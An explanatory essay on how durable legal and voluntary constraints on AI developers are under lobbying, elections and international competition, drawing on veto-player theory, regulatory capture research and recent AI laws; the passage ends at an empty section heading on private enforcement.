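# How durable external legal constraints on AI developers are under political pressure

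## What counts as an external legal constraint, and how one fails

An external legal constraint on an AI developer is a legally binding limit that the developer did not set and cannot lift alone. It could be a statute that requires a company to publish its safety tests, a court order against training on pirated books, or a clause in a union contract about what an employer may generate with AI. Legislatures have set many such limits in a short time. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in US state AI laws from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Most of these limits are too new for anyone to know how well they will withstand lobbying, elections and commercial rivalry. A constraint's durability is how much of its content and enforcement remains after a given time under such pressure.

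### Limits that companies set for themselves

AI companies also publish limits of their own, which can resemble law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, and it needed no legislature or court to do so. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the document a "voluntary framework", and its own board approves changes after consulting a trust that is part of the company's governance structure. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay its most capable models as needed if it clearly leads the field, or if it has strong evidence that its close competitors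 have all contained their own catastrophic risks.

The change was smaller than it first appeared. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and that the rewrite lowered none of the safeguards then in place. Anthropic (2026) explained the decision by citing ambiguous evidence about whether models had crossed its thresholds, "an anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It needed no outside agreement to make the change, and a company can tighten its own limits just as freely. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to raise its safety and security standards first.

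Such policies still matter a good deal in practice. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged the voluntary commitments of leading laboratories the weakest institutional design among them, but included them because they are the mechanism actually operating on the most capable systems. (The ratings are one analyst's judgment, as Rost acknowledges.)

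California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, is only partly an external constraint. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The law identifies them by computing power and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), each of these larger companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The company may make a material change to the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to have and follow a framework is therefore external, but the company chooses most of what goes into it, so the safeguards could weaken year after year without any change to the statute.

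### Where constraints come from

State-imposed constraints differ chiefly in who can undo them. An executive order is a president's directive to government agencies. It affects developers indirectly, through what the agencies demand of them or buy from them, and a later president can revoke it alone. An agency rule is a regulation that a government body issues under powers from a statute. The agency can withdraw it, though in the United States it usually has to publish a proposal and take comments first. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and normally only a legislature can repeal or amend it. A licence is a regulator's conditional permission for a particular firm or product, and the regulator can suspend it if the firm breaks the conditions. Licensing is more familiar in nuclear power and medicines than in AI, although Rost counts more than 1,250 medical devices with machine learning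 that had received US marketing authorisation by early 2025. Political scientists use the term veto point for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a rule. An executive order has one, the president, while a federal statute has at least three, the president and both chambers of Congress, unless the chambers have the votes to override a veto.

Other constraints begin with the people whom AI affects. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes, defines contestation as explicit demands on identifiable actors, as distinct from general criticism and quiet attempts to trick or avoid an algorithm. Contestation can lead to a judgment, which binds the parties until a higher court overturns it. It can also lead to a settlement, a contract that ends a lawsuit and that the company cannot leave without the consent of the other side or a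 court. A collective agreement between a union and an employer is also a contract, but it runs for a fixed term, so the union has to win its AI clauses again at each renewal. When residents persuade a local authority to refuse a permit for a data centre, the refusal stops only that project on that site, and the developer may well apply elsewhere.

Challenges to AI developers often produce no binding constraint. Protests by Google employees ended the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, but Google made that decision itself and could reverse it. Pi and colleagues contrast Maven with Project Nimbus, a later cloud contract with the Israeli government, where binding terms prevented Google from withdrawing and the protests achieved little.

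The two origins often mix. The US Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, is a statute, but Pi and colleagues trace it to long advocacy by survivors of deepfake harassment and by public-interest groups. Contestation can also depend on statute. In their settlement with Anthropic, the plaintiffs in a copyright lawsuit won compensation and changes to the company's handling of training data, which they could do only because copyright law gave them grounds to sue. If Congress narrowed that law, the settlement would presumably stand as a contract, but the next group of authors to sue would have a weaker claim.

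An account of each mixed case should state who secured the constraint and which legal instrument now keeps it in force. Otherwise, people could cite the Take It Down Act as proof either that statutes last or that campaigners' victories last.

### Six ways of failing

Suppose a state passes a law requiring every frontier developer to have an outside auditor test a model before release. This hypothetical law could fail in any of the following ways.

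| Way of failing | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | An authority with the power to do so removes the rule. | A new majority in the legislature strikes out the audit law. |
| Delay | The rule stays, but its duties begin later than planned. | The legislature moves the first audits from 2027 to 2030. |
| Dilution | An amendment keeps the rule in force but removes or weakens its duties. | Developers may now fill in a questionnaire in place of the audit. |
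| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law. | Congress forbids states to require audits of AI models. |
| Non-enforcement | The rule stands, and the responsible authority does not act on violations. | The audit office has two employees and opens no case in four years. |
| Circumvention | The developer arranges its affairs so that the rule does not reach it. | A company trains its model just below the computing threshold in the law. |

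A court ruling that strikes down a law has the same effect as repeal, so it counts as repeal here. Floor preemption is a milder form of preemption that displaces only state laws weaker than the federal standard. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, is harder to classify. Expiry on schedule is what the legislature originally intended, but if lobbyists persuaded it not to renew the rule, the expiry is effectively a repeal.

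Real cases do not always fit one category. On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act. This formally ended the old law but in substance diluted it, since the new law still requires notices but, in the words of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, which has largely avoided payment by arguing that it has no presence or customers in Europe. This is circumvention because the authorities did act, although from outside the unpaid fines look just like a failure to enforce.

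The losing side of a lawsuit can delay a legal constraint, just as a legislature can. In a case that Pi and colleagues follow over fourteen years, disabled residents of Idaho challenged the formula the state used to set their care budgets, and in 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement. The state had still not fully implemented it when the study appeared in 2026. The defendant was a public agency using an algorithm, not an AI developer, but a company under a court order has the same incentive to delay.

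### Measuring durability

The simplest measure counts repeals. The yearly hazard of repeal, written h, is the probability that an authority repeals a rule during a given year if the rule was in force when the year began. If the hazard stays the same from year to year, the share of rules that survive t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t.

At a hazard of 5% a year, meaning that 5% of the surviving rules fail each year, about 60% of rules survive a decade (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60) and half are gone after about 13.5 years. At 15% a year, about 20% survive a decade and half are gone after a little over four years. Both rates are illustrations, not estimates for AI law.

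The hazard probably isn't constant. A rule may be in most danger just after an election, or in its first years, before anyone has come to depend on it. A law in force also creates supporters or opponents who affect its later survival. This effect, called policy feedback, can lower or raise the hazard over time. If the hazard were 15% a year for three years and then fell to 3%, about half the rules would reach their tenth year. Someone who projected the first three years forward would expect only a fifth to do so.

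Seeing few repeals over a couple of years is also weak evidence about how long rules will last, a problem that bears directly on AI. If ten rules are followed for two years, on average about one will be repealed at an annual hazard of 5%, and nearly three at 15%. But chance plays a large part in so small a group. Even at the higher rate, there is almost a one in five chance of seeing one repeal or none, assuming each rule's fate is independent of the others'.

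Counting repeals also misses cases where a weaker rule replaces a stronger one. A 2024 US federal memorandum required government agencies to notify people about the use of AI, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues report that its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight, along with an older duty to list the AI systems in use, but removed notice and opt-out. A tally of whether a federal AI memorandum was in force would show no break, even though agencies no longer had to tell the people affected that they were using AI. These memoranda bind agencies directly and their suppliers only indirectly, but other legal constraints could be weakened in the same way.

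Enforcement can disappear even less visibly. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some of the others may have been implemented without a public record, so the figure doesn't show how many were neglected. Enforcement depends heavily on who can act when a duty goes unmet. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right, so a resident who receives no notice cannot use the framework to enforce that duty. A private right of action lets affected people sue over a violation without waiting for a regulator, which makes enforcement less dependent on an agency's budget and willingness to act.

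Together, these losses can be larger than the repeals. If 100 hypothetical rules face a 5% annual hazard of repeal, about 60 are still in force after ten years. If legislatures have removed the main duties from 20 of those, and regulators ignore half of the other 40, only 20 rules still constrain anyone. That is about the number that would remain in force after ten years with a 15% annual hazard.

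### Pressures on a constraint, and four views of them

Lobbying is the most visible pressure on AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. A change of government can also bring in people who never wanted a rule, or people who want a stronger one. The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what the new majority would do on AI.

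Companies and countries each fear that restraint will give a rival the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME the company rewrote its policy because it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". An external constraint that binds every competitor removes part of that fear, but only within its jurisdiction.

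People who study or fight over these rules disagree about what helps a rule withstand political pressure. Some think legal form protects it, because a statute with several veto points is harder to undo than an order that one official can revoke. Others are more pessimistic and think lobbying and competition weaken rules whatever their form. Some expect rules that people had to fight for to last longer, because those people remain to defend them. Others question whether durability is a good goal, arguing that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and that lawmakers should keep rules easy to change.

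## The view that legal form protects a rule

Some people think a rule's legal form protects it because the form determines who must agree to undo it. If they are right, opponents of an AI law could win the presidency and both chambers of Congress and still fail to repeal it.

### Veto players and pivotal votes

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the argument its general form in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He used the term "veto players" for the holders of veto points. He counted both those that a constitution creates and the parties in a governing coalition, which usually play the same part in parliamentary systems. A policy's winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player would accept in its place. When the winset is small, nobody can move policy far, a condition that Tsebelis calls policy stability.

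In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) groups Italy and the United States as countries with many veto players, although Italy has a parliamentary system with many parties and the United States has a presidential system with two. Greece and the United Kingdom each have one veto player. Tsebelis claims only that policy may be unstable in countries with a single veto player. A British government with a parliamentary majority can easily repeal an AI law, but it may not want to.

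Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* applies similar reasoning to Congress. Ending debate on most bills takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, so a minority can filibuster, or block a bill by keeping debate open. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Krehbiel therefore argued that the decisive vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, and that the vote completing a simple majority matters less. Magazinnik's MIT course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the order of moves. The median legislator, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The senator with the sixtieth vote then decides whether debate ends, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress may try to override a veto.

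Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, found that supermajority rules predictably produce gridlock whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency. A party that wins an election may therefore still be unable to repeal a law.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, policies are placed on a scale of strictness from 0 (no rule) to 10 (very strict), and everyone prefers whichever policy is closer to their own position. A federal statute requiring audits of AI models is at 5, and the median member of the House is at 3. Counting from the most lenient senator to the strictest, the sixtieth, whose vote is needed to end debate on a weaker bill, is at 6.

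The median House member would support moving the statute from 5 to anywhere between 1 and 5, and the senator would support moving it to anywhere between 5 and 7. No change has the support of both, so the statute stays at 5, even if the president is at 2 and would sign a weaker one. If the audit duty had been an executive order, that president would have moved it to 2 immediately on taking office.

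A statute anywhere from 3 to 6 is equally safe, but a stricter one is not. If the statute were at 8, the senator would accept anything down to 4, because 4 and 8 are equally far from 6, and the House could cut the rule to 4. A statute at 9 could fall to 3. Magazinnik also concludes from the model that moderate policies are hard to move and extreme ones can move a long way. This suggests that people drafting an AI law could end up with a weaker rule by asking for too much than by asking for less.

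The example also shows why counting veto points can mislead. If an election moves the sixtieth senator from 6 to 4, the number of veto points stays the same, but the statute can now fall to 3. If a committee chair at 4 gains a veto instead, the chair blocks nothing that the House median and the senator at 6 don't already block between them. Tsebelis treats such a player as "absorbed" by the others, according to Wikisum, a site of reading notes on political science. In his theory, stability depends on the number of veto players, the distance between them and the unity within each.

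Unity matters most when a bill covers several issues. Tsebelis gives each collective veto player a centre and a radius r, a rough measure of its members' disunity. If the current policy is a distance d from the centre, every alternative that a majority of the group would accept lies within

d + 2r

of that centre. For a single person r is zero, so an official one unit from the current law refuses anything more than one unit away. A divided committee whose centre is also one unit away, with r = 0.5, might accept a package up to two units away. A sponsor who cannot repeal an AI law by itself may therefore succeed by adding concessions on another subject.

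### What the view predicts

| Kind of rule | Who must agree to weaken it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | It lasts until a president who dislikes it takes office. |
| US agency rule | The agency, usually after public comment, and a court if someone sues | It takes longer to undo than an order, but a determined administration can do it. |
| State statute | The governor and, in nearly every state, two chambers | It is fairly safe when they disagree and exposed when they think alike. |
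| EU regulation | The European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council | It is very stable unless all three want a change. |
| Right in the US Constitution | Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states | It is close to permanent, though courts may reinterpret it. |

The EU prediction depends on unusually demanding voting rules. Tsebelis described a triple majority in the Council under the Nice Treaty of 2001. Today a measure usually needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Commission normally has to propose a change first, so it can block a weaker rule by not proposing it. But if the Commission itself wants a weaker rule, its control over proposals helps the existing rule's opponents.

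Constitutional rights are the most durable legal form, but they mostly bind governments, so they rarely limit a private developer directly. Companies can also invoke these rights against AI laws, for instance by claiming that a disclosure duty violates their freedom of speech.

Gridlock in Washington helps protect state laws because preemption normally requires a federal statute. Suppose a state's audit law is at 5 and a bill in Congress would replace it with a national standard at 2. The House median and the president prefer the bill, but the senator at 6 refuses to end debate. Supporters of preemption would have to offer a standard of at least 5, which the House would reject, or give the senator a concession on another issue. Gridlock doesn't protect the law from the state's own legislature, and a court could still rule that the Constitution or an existing federal statute already displaces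 it.

### Agencies built to outlast their makers

Legislators can also protect a policy through the design of the agency that runs it. Terry Moe argued in 1989 that the winners of a political fight, knowing that they may lose the next one, try to insulate a new agency from future governments. But they rarely design it alone. According to Wikisum's notes on his article, opponents always look for structures that will hinder the agency's work and open it to outside control. A bargain over an AI safety agency might give its director a fixed term but require so many reviews that the agency could seldom act, in which case it would last without constraining anyone very much.

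*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* objects that such theories ignore differences in rival groups' electoral prospects. It models the contest as a repeated game, in which a party that expects to lose office again has some reason to spare its opponents' programmes in the hope that they will spare its own. A party confident of staying in power has less reason for restraint. An agency's survival may therefore depend on how evenly matched the parties are, as well as on its legal design.

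Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made a related case for administrative procedure in 1987. As Wikisum quotes them, legislators can design procedures so that some of the burden of enforcement falls on "constituents and the courts". If an agency must publish its plans and answer comments, the groups that the law was meant to help learn of those plans in advance and may have grounds to sue. Legislators then do not have to watch the agency themselves, and a new administration cannot quietly drop a rule.

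But procedures do not always favour the people legislators meant them to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the doctors the reform was supposed to benefit. According to the study, Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways. If AI rules went through a similar comment process, developers would probably be the best-equipped participants, and the process could help them weaken a rule as easily as it could help others defend it.

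### The claim about AI rules

Gaikwad and colleagues briefly apply the idea to AI in their 2026 study, concluding that an instrument's form "decides how long a protection lasts". They focus on recourse, meaning a person's ability to challenge an AI-assisted decision and have it corrected. They argue that recourse created by administrative policy arrives quickly but is easy to revoke, while recourse created by statute takes longer to arrive but lasts. Their examples include Canada, where recourse rests on a Treasury Board directive that the executive can amend. They also class North Carolina's duty to notify people about AI as revocable, because it is set by executive policy.

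The passage relies on a handful of public cases and does not test the claim statistically. One of those cases fits the general conclusion poorly. The US government's lists of its AI systems, which began under an executive requirement in December 2020, outlasted the federal duty to notify people. Both protections came from the executive branch, so that origin alone cannot explain why only one lasted. Legislation may have helped the lists last, since Congress wrote a similar duty into the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. They may also have survived because they were useful to officials and imposed little on anyone else.

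The legislative examples are mixed too. The EU put recourse duties into its AI Act, which as a regulation is among the most protected forms of law. An amending regulation nevertheless postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, to 2 December 2027. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law, so it illustrates the difficulty of passing a statute but isn't evidence of how long statutes last.

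North Carolina illustrates the same difficulty. Gaikwad and colleagues found that the governor could create AI oversight teams by executive order, but a private right of action required legislation. Two bills with enforcement provisions had been in committee since 2025, and legislators had not voted either down. If neither passes, a weaker executive order that takes effect this year could protect more people. Comparing surviving statutes with revoked orders misses this possibility because it leaves out the many proposals that never became statutes.

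### Where the protection runs out

Veto points preserve a rule's defects as well as its strengths. Suppose developers find a way around part of the audit law, and its real effect slips from 5 to 4. The senator at 6 wants to close the gap, but the median House member at 3 prefers the weaker result and blocks the fix. *Revolving Gridlock* describes a comparable failure over the US minimum wage before George H. W. Bush became president. Conservative senators filibustered an increase until Democratic leaders dropped it, and the House set its own bill aside. The existing minimum wage remained law while inflation reduced its value. Tsebelis doesn't take a position on whether policy stability is desirable, because that depends on whether the existing policy is good.

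Reconciliation, a special process for bills on spending and taxes, lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, with no filibuster. If the senator who completes that majority stands at 4, the audit statute can fall from 5 to 3. Senate rules exclude provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget, but sponsors can try to make a provision qualify by writing it as a condition on federal money. A majority of senators could also abolish the filibuster itself, since it is a Senate rule.

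Annual funding is an even greater weakness because it changes the legal default. Tsebelis notes that veto players compare a proposal with whatever happens if they fail to agree, which is usually the existing policy. An audit statute continues when Congress does nothing, but the audit office's appropriation runs out. Suppose the office's funding is on the same scale, with 5 as full funding and 0 as none. The House median can now offer 3, and the senator at 6, who could block repeal, has to accept this cut because the alternative is 0. Congress often extends the previous year's funding temporarily, which softens the effect. A sunset clause creates a similar problem for the statute itself.

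The power to block changes to a law also doesn't compel anyone to enforce it. Tsebelis expects officials and judges to act more independently where legislators struggle to change the law, because legislators also struggle to overrule them. In the example, an official could apply the audit statute as if it were set anywhere between 3 and 6, because the House median and the senator would never agree on a correction. An administration hostile to the law could therefore enforce it as if it were set at 3, without any action by Congress.

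Congress may not want to correct the administration. Foster (2021) argues in *Three Essays on Executive Action* that the standard gridlock model cannot explain why members of Congress fail to legislate when they expect a president to act alone. They may prefer to give up authority to the president to avoid attacks from voters or interest groups. When an AI statute leaves its important details to the president, those details are probably no more secure than an executive order.

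If a statute lets private parties sue to enforce it, a court could apply it more strictly than officials would. But supporters usually have to get that right to sue through the legislature first, and opponents can try to remove it at each point where they could block the bill.

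## The view that lobbying and competition wear rules down

A veto point protects a rule only while whoever holds it wants to keep the rule. Lobbyists can change that person's mind or focus on the officials who fund and enforce the rule, and they can try again every year. Some scholars therefore expect limits on companies to weaken over time, whatever their legal form. Competition between countries adds pressure, because a government may relax its rules when it fears a rival will.

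### Why five companies can outlobby 100 million people

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when all of them would gain. In a large group, one person's contribution barely changes the outcome, and everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. Small groups have less of this problem because a single member may gain enough to justify acting alone.

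Suppose that repealing the hypothetical audit law would save each of five developers $200 million a year and cost each of 100 million residents $20 a year, perhaps through fraud that an audit would have prevented. The residents would lose $2 billion a year in total, twice the developers' $1 billion gain. If the developers equally split the cost of a $50 million repeal campaign, each pays $10 million, and one year's expected savings exceed that if the campaign raises the chance of repeal by more than 5 percentage points. A developer paying for the whole campaign would need an increase of more than 25 points.

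The residents could match that budget with 50 cents each. But a resident who keeps the 50 cents is no worse off, because whether the campaign saves the law depends on what everyone else gives. Most residents won't learn that the law is at risk, since finding out would take time they value at more than $20. If one in a thousand gave the full $20 anyway, their campaign would raise $2 million.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler used similar reasoning in a general account of regulation, *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that a legislator who refuses an industry's request makes a wealthy enemy, while most of the voters who benefit from the refusal don't notice. Stigler concluded that industries usually get the regulation they want and that burdensome rules are exceptions.

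He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold off a new competitor. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried goods over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on the licensing of occupations, gave weaker results. Both tests concern who gets a rule and what it contains, not how long it lasts.

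In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in which a new commission starts out with public support and a zeal to regulate. Public attention then moves on, while the commission deals with the same companies every day, and in its later years it mostly protects them. If he was right, an AI regulator would be strictest in its first years, and a statute could remain in force after the willingness to enforce it had faded.

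Scholars now use the term regulatory capture for this bending of regulation towards the industry. Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where regulation harms the public on balance, from weak capture, where it still helps but less than it could. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. A weakly captured audit office might keep inspecting models but ask easier questions.

### What happens after a reform passes

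In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined why some widely praised reforms last while others unravel, with cases including taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and government procurement. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains that Patashnik was interested in reforms that serve the general public but have no powerful interest group behind them and often have one against them. Patashnik found that the reforms that lasted had broken up the old network of agencies and interest groups around a policy and changed who had a stake in it.

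Patashnik and Zelizer's 2013 article *The Struggle to Remake Politics* describes how such reforms can be undone. Public attention is high when the law passes and then fades, just as the groups that lost money prepare to challenge it again. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 was meant to simplify the tax code, but it left Congress's procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists later won many new loopholes. Airline deregulation lasted longer. Congress abolished the board that had shielded airlines from competition, and airlines that could not adapt merged or went out of business.

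A law can also create its own defenders through policy feedback, as Medicare did among older Americans. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that this happens less reliably than many scholars assume, and that it is more likely when the benefits are large, arrive early and are easy to trace to the law. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, promised a safer financial system, which is valuable but hard for any one voter to notice. In the first quarter of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on it. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 rule-making deadlines that had passed. Some of those rules would probably have been late anyway because they were so complicated. But Patashnik and Zelizer also found that Congress had refused to raise the regulators' budgets significantly, and that banks seemed to prefer a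 diluted law to repeal.

Even a large and active group of beneficiaries may not protect a law from repeal. In 1988 Congress voted by a wide margin to expand Medicare. The expansion included prescription drug coverage and came with an extra premium that reached $800 for the richest older people. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support fell even among poorer people who stood to gain the most. Congress repealed the law about a year later, and hardly anyone wanted to use the usual veto points to block the repeal.

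An AI audit law would have a similar difficulty, because its main benefit is harm that doesn't happen. But it would create paid work for auditors, and Patashnik and Zelizer note that service providers sometimes keep a reform in place because they earn money from it. Developers that had reorganised their work around audits might also see less to gain from repeal. A law that only required companies to publish a document would probably create fewer defenders.

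### How AI companies influence policy

Research on AI companies' political influence is newer and harder to quantify. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The channel of influence the experts named most often was agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials think about, ahead of direct advocacy for particular policies. They worried mainly about missing or weak rules, and about rules that favoured some goals too heavily. The interviews help identify channels of influence, but they predate much of the present legislation and cannot show how much any channel changed a law.

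In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson applies Olson's and Stigler's arguments to AI. Officials know less than companies do about how AI systems work and how people use them, so they ask the companies for advice. A large developer can then recommend its own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to comply. Dickinson would rather leave most AI problems to existing general law, such as the law on fraud and injury.

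His argument complicates the idea that lobbying wears rules down. If a rule keeps competitors out, the largest developers may defend it for decades, so its long survival would be weak evidence that it constrains them.

### Two countries, each afraid of the other

Competition between countries can weaken rules even if no company lobbies. In the table below, two countries each choose whether to keep strict AI rules or relax them. Each cell lists country A's payoff, then country B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

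| | B keeps strict rules | B relaxes its rules |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps strict rules | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A relaxes its rules | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both keep their rules, which gives each a payoff of 4. A country that relaxes alone gets ahead but takes on more danger, so it gets 3, and the country left behind gets 0. If both relax, each gets 2. Country A therefore keeps its rules if it is sure that B will, but relaxes them if it expects B to relax, since 2 is better than 0.

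Suppose A thinks B will stay strict with probability p. Strict rules then give A an expected payoff of 4p, and relaxed rules give 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Strict rules are better for A only if p is above two-thirds, so A will relax if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that B will, even though neither country wants to relax first. B faces the same calculation and may also worry about A's doubts.

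Inspections or regular talks could help by making each country more confident in the other. They would help less if relaxing alone were worth 5. Each country would then do better by relaxing its rules, whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma). Only an agreement with penalties for cheating would be likely to hold.

Companies can add to these fears by threatening to move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Gilad Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its regulations were too onerous. The EU has since postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, but the sequence alone doesn't show that competition caused the delay.

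### The race with China

In the United States, the rival in this argument is usually China. Abiri collects examples from government and industry. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The next month OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition in AI.

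National security gives lobbyists a much better argument than cost does. The residents in the audit example might accept losing $20 a year if they believed that doing so kept their country safe. A legislator who would be embarrassed to repeal a rule just to save a company money can justify the repeal as a matter of defence.

Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that AI raises real security problems but argues that deregulation makes them worse. He first argues that moving faster through deregulation does not produce a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread too quickly. He reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

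He also disputes how much regulation slows companies down. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites on this point, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness, concerns environmental law. AI rules may work differently, particularly if they delay a model's release in a market where products change every few months.

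Finally, he argues that governments could weaken security if they drop safeguards such as model evaluations and the screening of DNA orders, because groups with modest resources could then find it easier to make biological weapons. In the longer run, countries racing to build more capable systems could deploy ones that nobody can control.

If Abiri is right that leads are short, a country that keeps its rules while the other relaxes loses less than in the table. If its payoff rises from 0 to 1.5 and the other numbers stay the same, strict rules are better for A whenever p is above one-third, that is, whenever the chance that B will relax is below two in three. Lowering the payoff when both relax, to reflect the shared danger, would make strict rules even more attractive.

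The evidence on the performance gap is inconclusive. It dates from 2025 or earlier, and one period of catching up doesn't guarantee another. Even a lead of a few months could be decisive if the leader used it to speed up its research or to attack a rival's computer networks. If capabilities spread as fast as Abiri thinks, one country's strict rules offer it limited protection against dangerous systems built elsewhere. His argument is strongest as a case for several countries to regulate together.

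Governments also act on what they believe the payoffs are. Abiri thinks the race argument persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story, so better evidence may not be enough to dislodge it.

### When lobbying fails

The pessimistic view can be overstated. A ProMarket reassessment of Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, with his famous line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example. Companies do sometimes face rules they fought hard to prevent, such as Connecticut's broad AI law.

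Companies also sometimes want rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that medicines are safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. Large AI developers might value an audit law for the same reason. But Stigler observed that small firms often have more political influence than their market share would suggest. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. California's SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from its extra duties. This makes the law fairer to new companies, but it gives the largest developers less reason to defend the law, because it does less to hold back their competitors.

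Developers' interests can conflict too. Suppose one of the five companies in the example sells mainly to hospitals and banks that want audited models. Repeal would save it $200 million a year, but it would lose $300 million in sales to cheaper rivals. Keeping the law is then worth $100 million a year to the company, far more than to any resident. Organised groups outside the industry can also counter its lobbying, as farmers with trucks seem to have done against the railways.

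Public alarm can also limit an industry's influence. Stigler himself thought that democratic politics responds to majorities' strong preferences and neglects their weak ones. A serious AI accident could turn a loss that residents barely notice into an issue that decides their votes. Olson thought that a single industry was powerful on narrow questions but less so on questions that divided the whole country, where it had to face other large organisations. He also admitted that his theory was not very useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. This is an important limitation for AI, where some campaigners act out of moral concern and have no financial stake in the rules.

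Alarm fades, and AI groups can keep spending on elections after it does, but a regulator's decline need not be permanent. Weingast (1978) modelled a cycle in which companies dominate an agency when voters stop caring about its work, and the agency recovers when voters start rewarding politicians for action again. His tentative tests, using congressional funding decisions, counted against Bernstein's life cycle. An AI regulator that looks captured in a quiet year might therefore recover after an accident if the legislature has left its powers in place.

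## The view that constraints won by contestation last longer

Some scholars think constraints that people win and enforce through lawsuits, union bargaining or campaigns should outlast those that depend on officials. A regulator may do little in the years between accidents, but on this view a law can still constrain companies in those years if the people it protects can sue violators themselves.

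Much of the theory comes from research on private enforcement, in which a legislature relies on people outside government to enforce a law. *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011) uses the term "private enforcement regime" for the rules that accompany a right to sue, such as who may bring a case, who pays the lawyers and how much a winner can recover. These rules strongly affect how many people sue. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a worker who spends $100,000 to win $20,000 ends up $80,000 poorer. A fee-shifting provision, which makes a losing defendant pay the winner's legal costs, could make the same claim worth bringing.

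### Why Congress encouraged lawsuits

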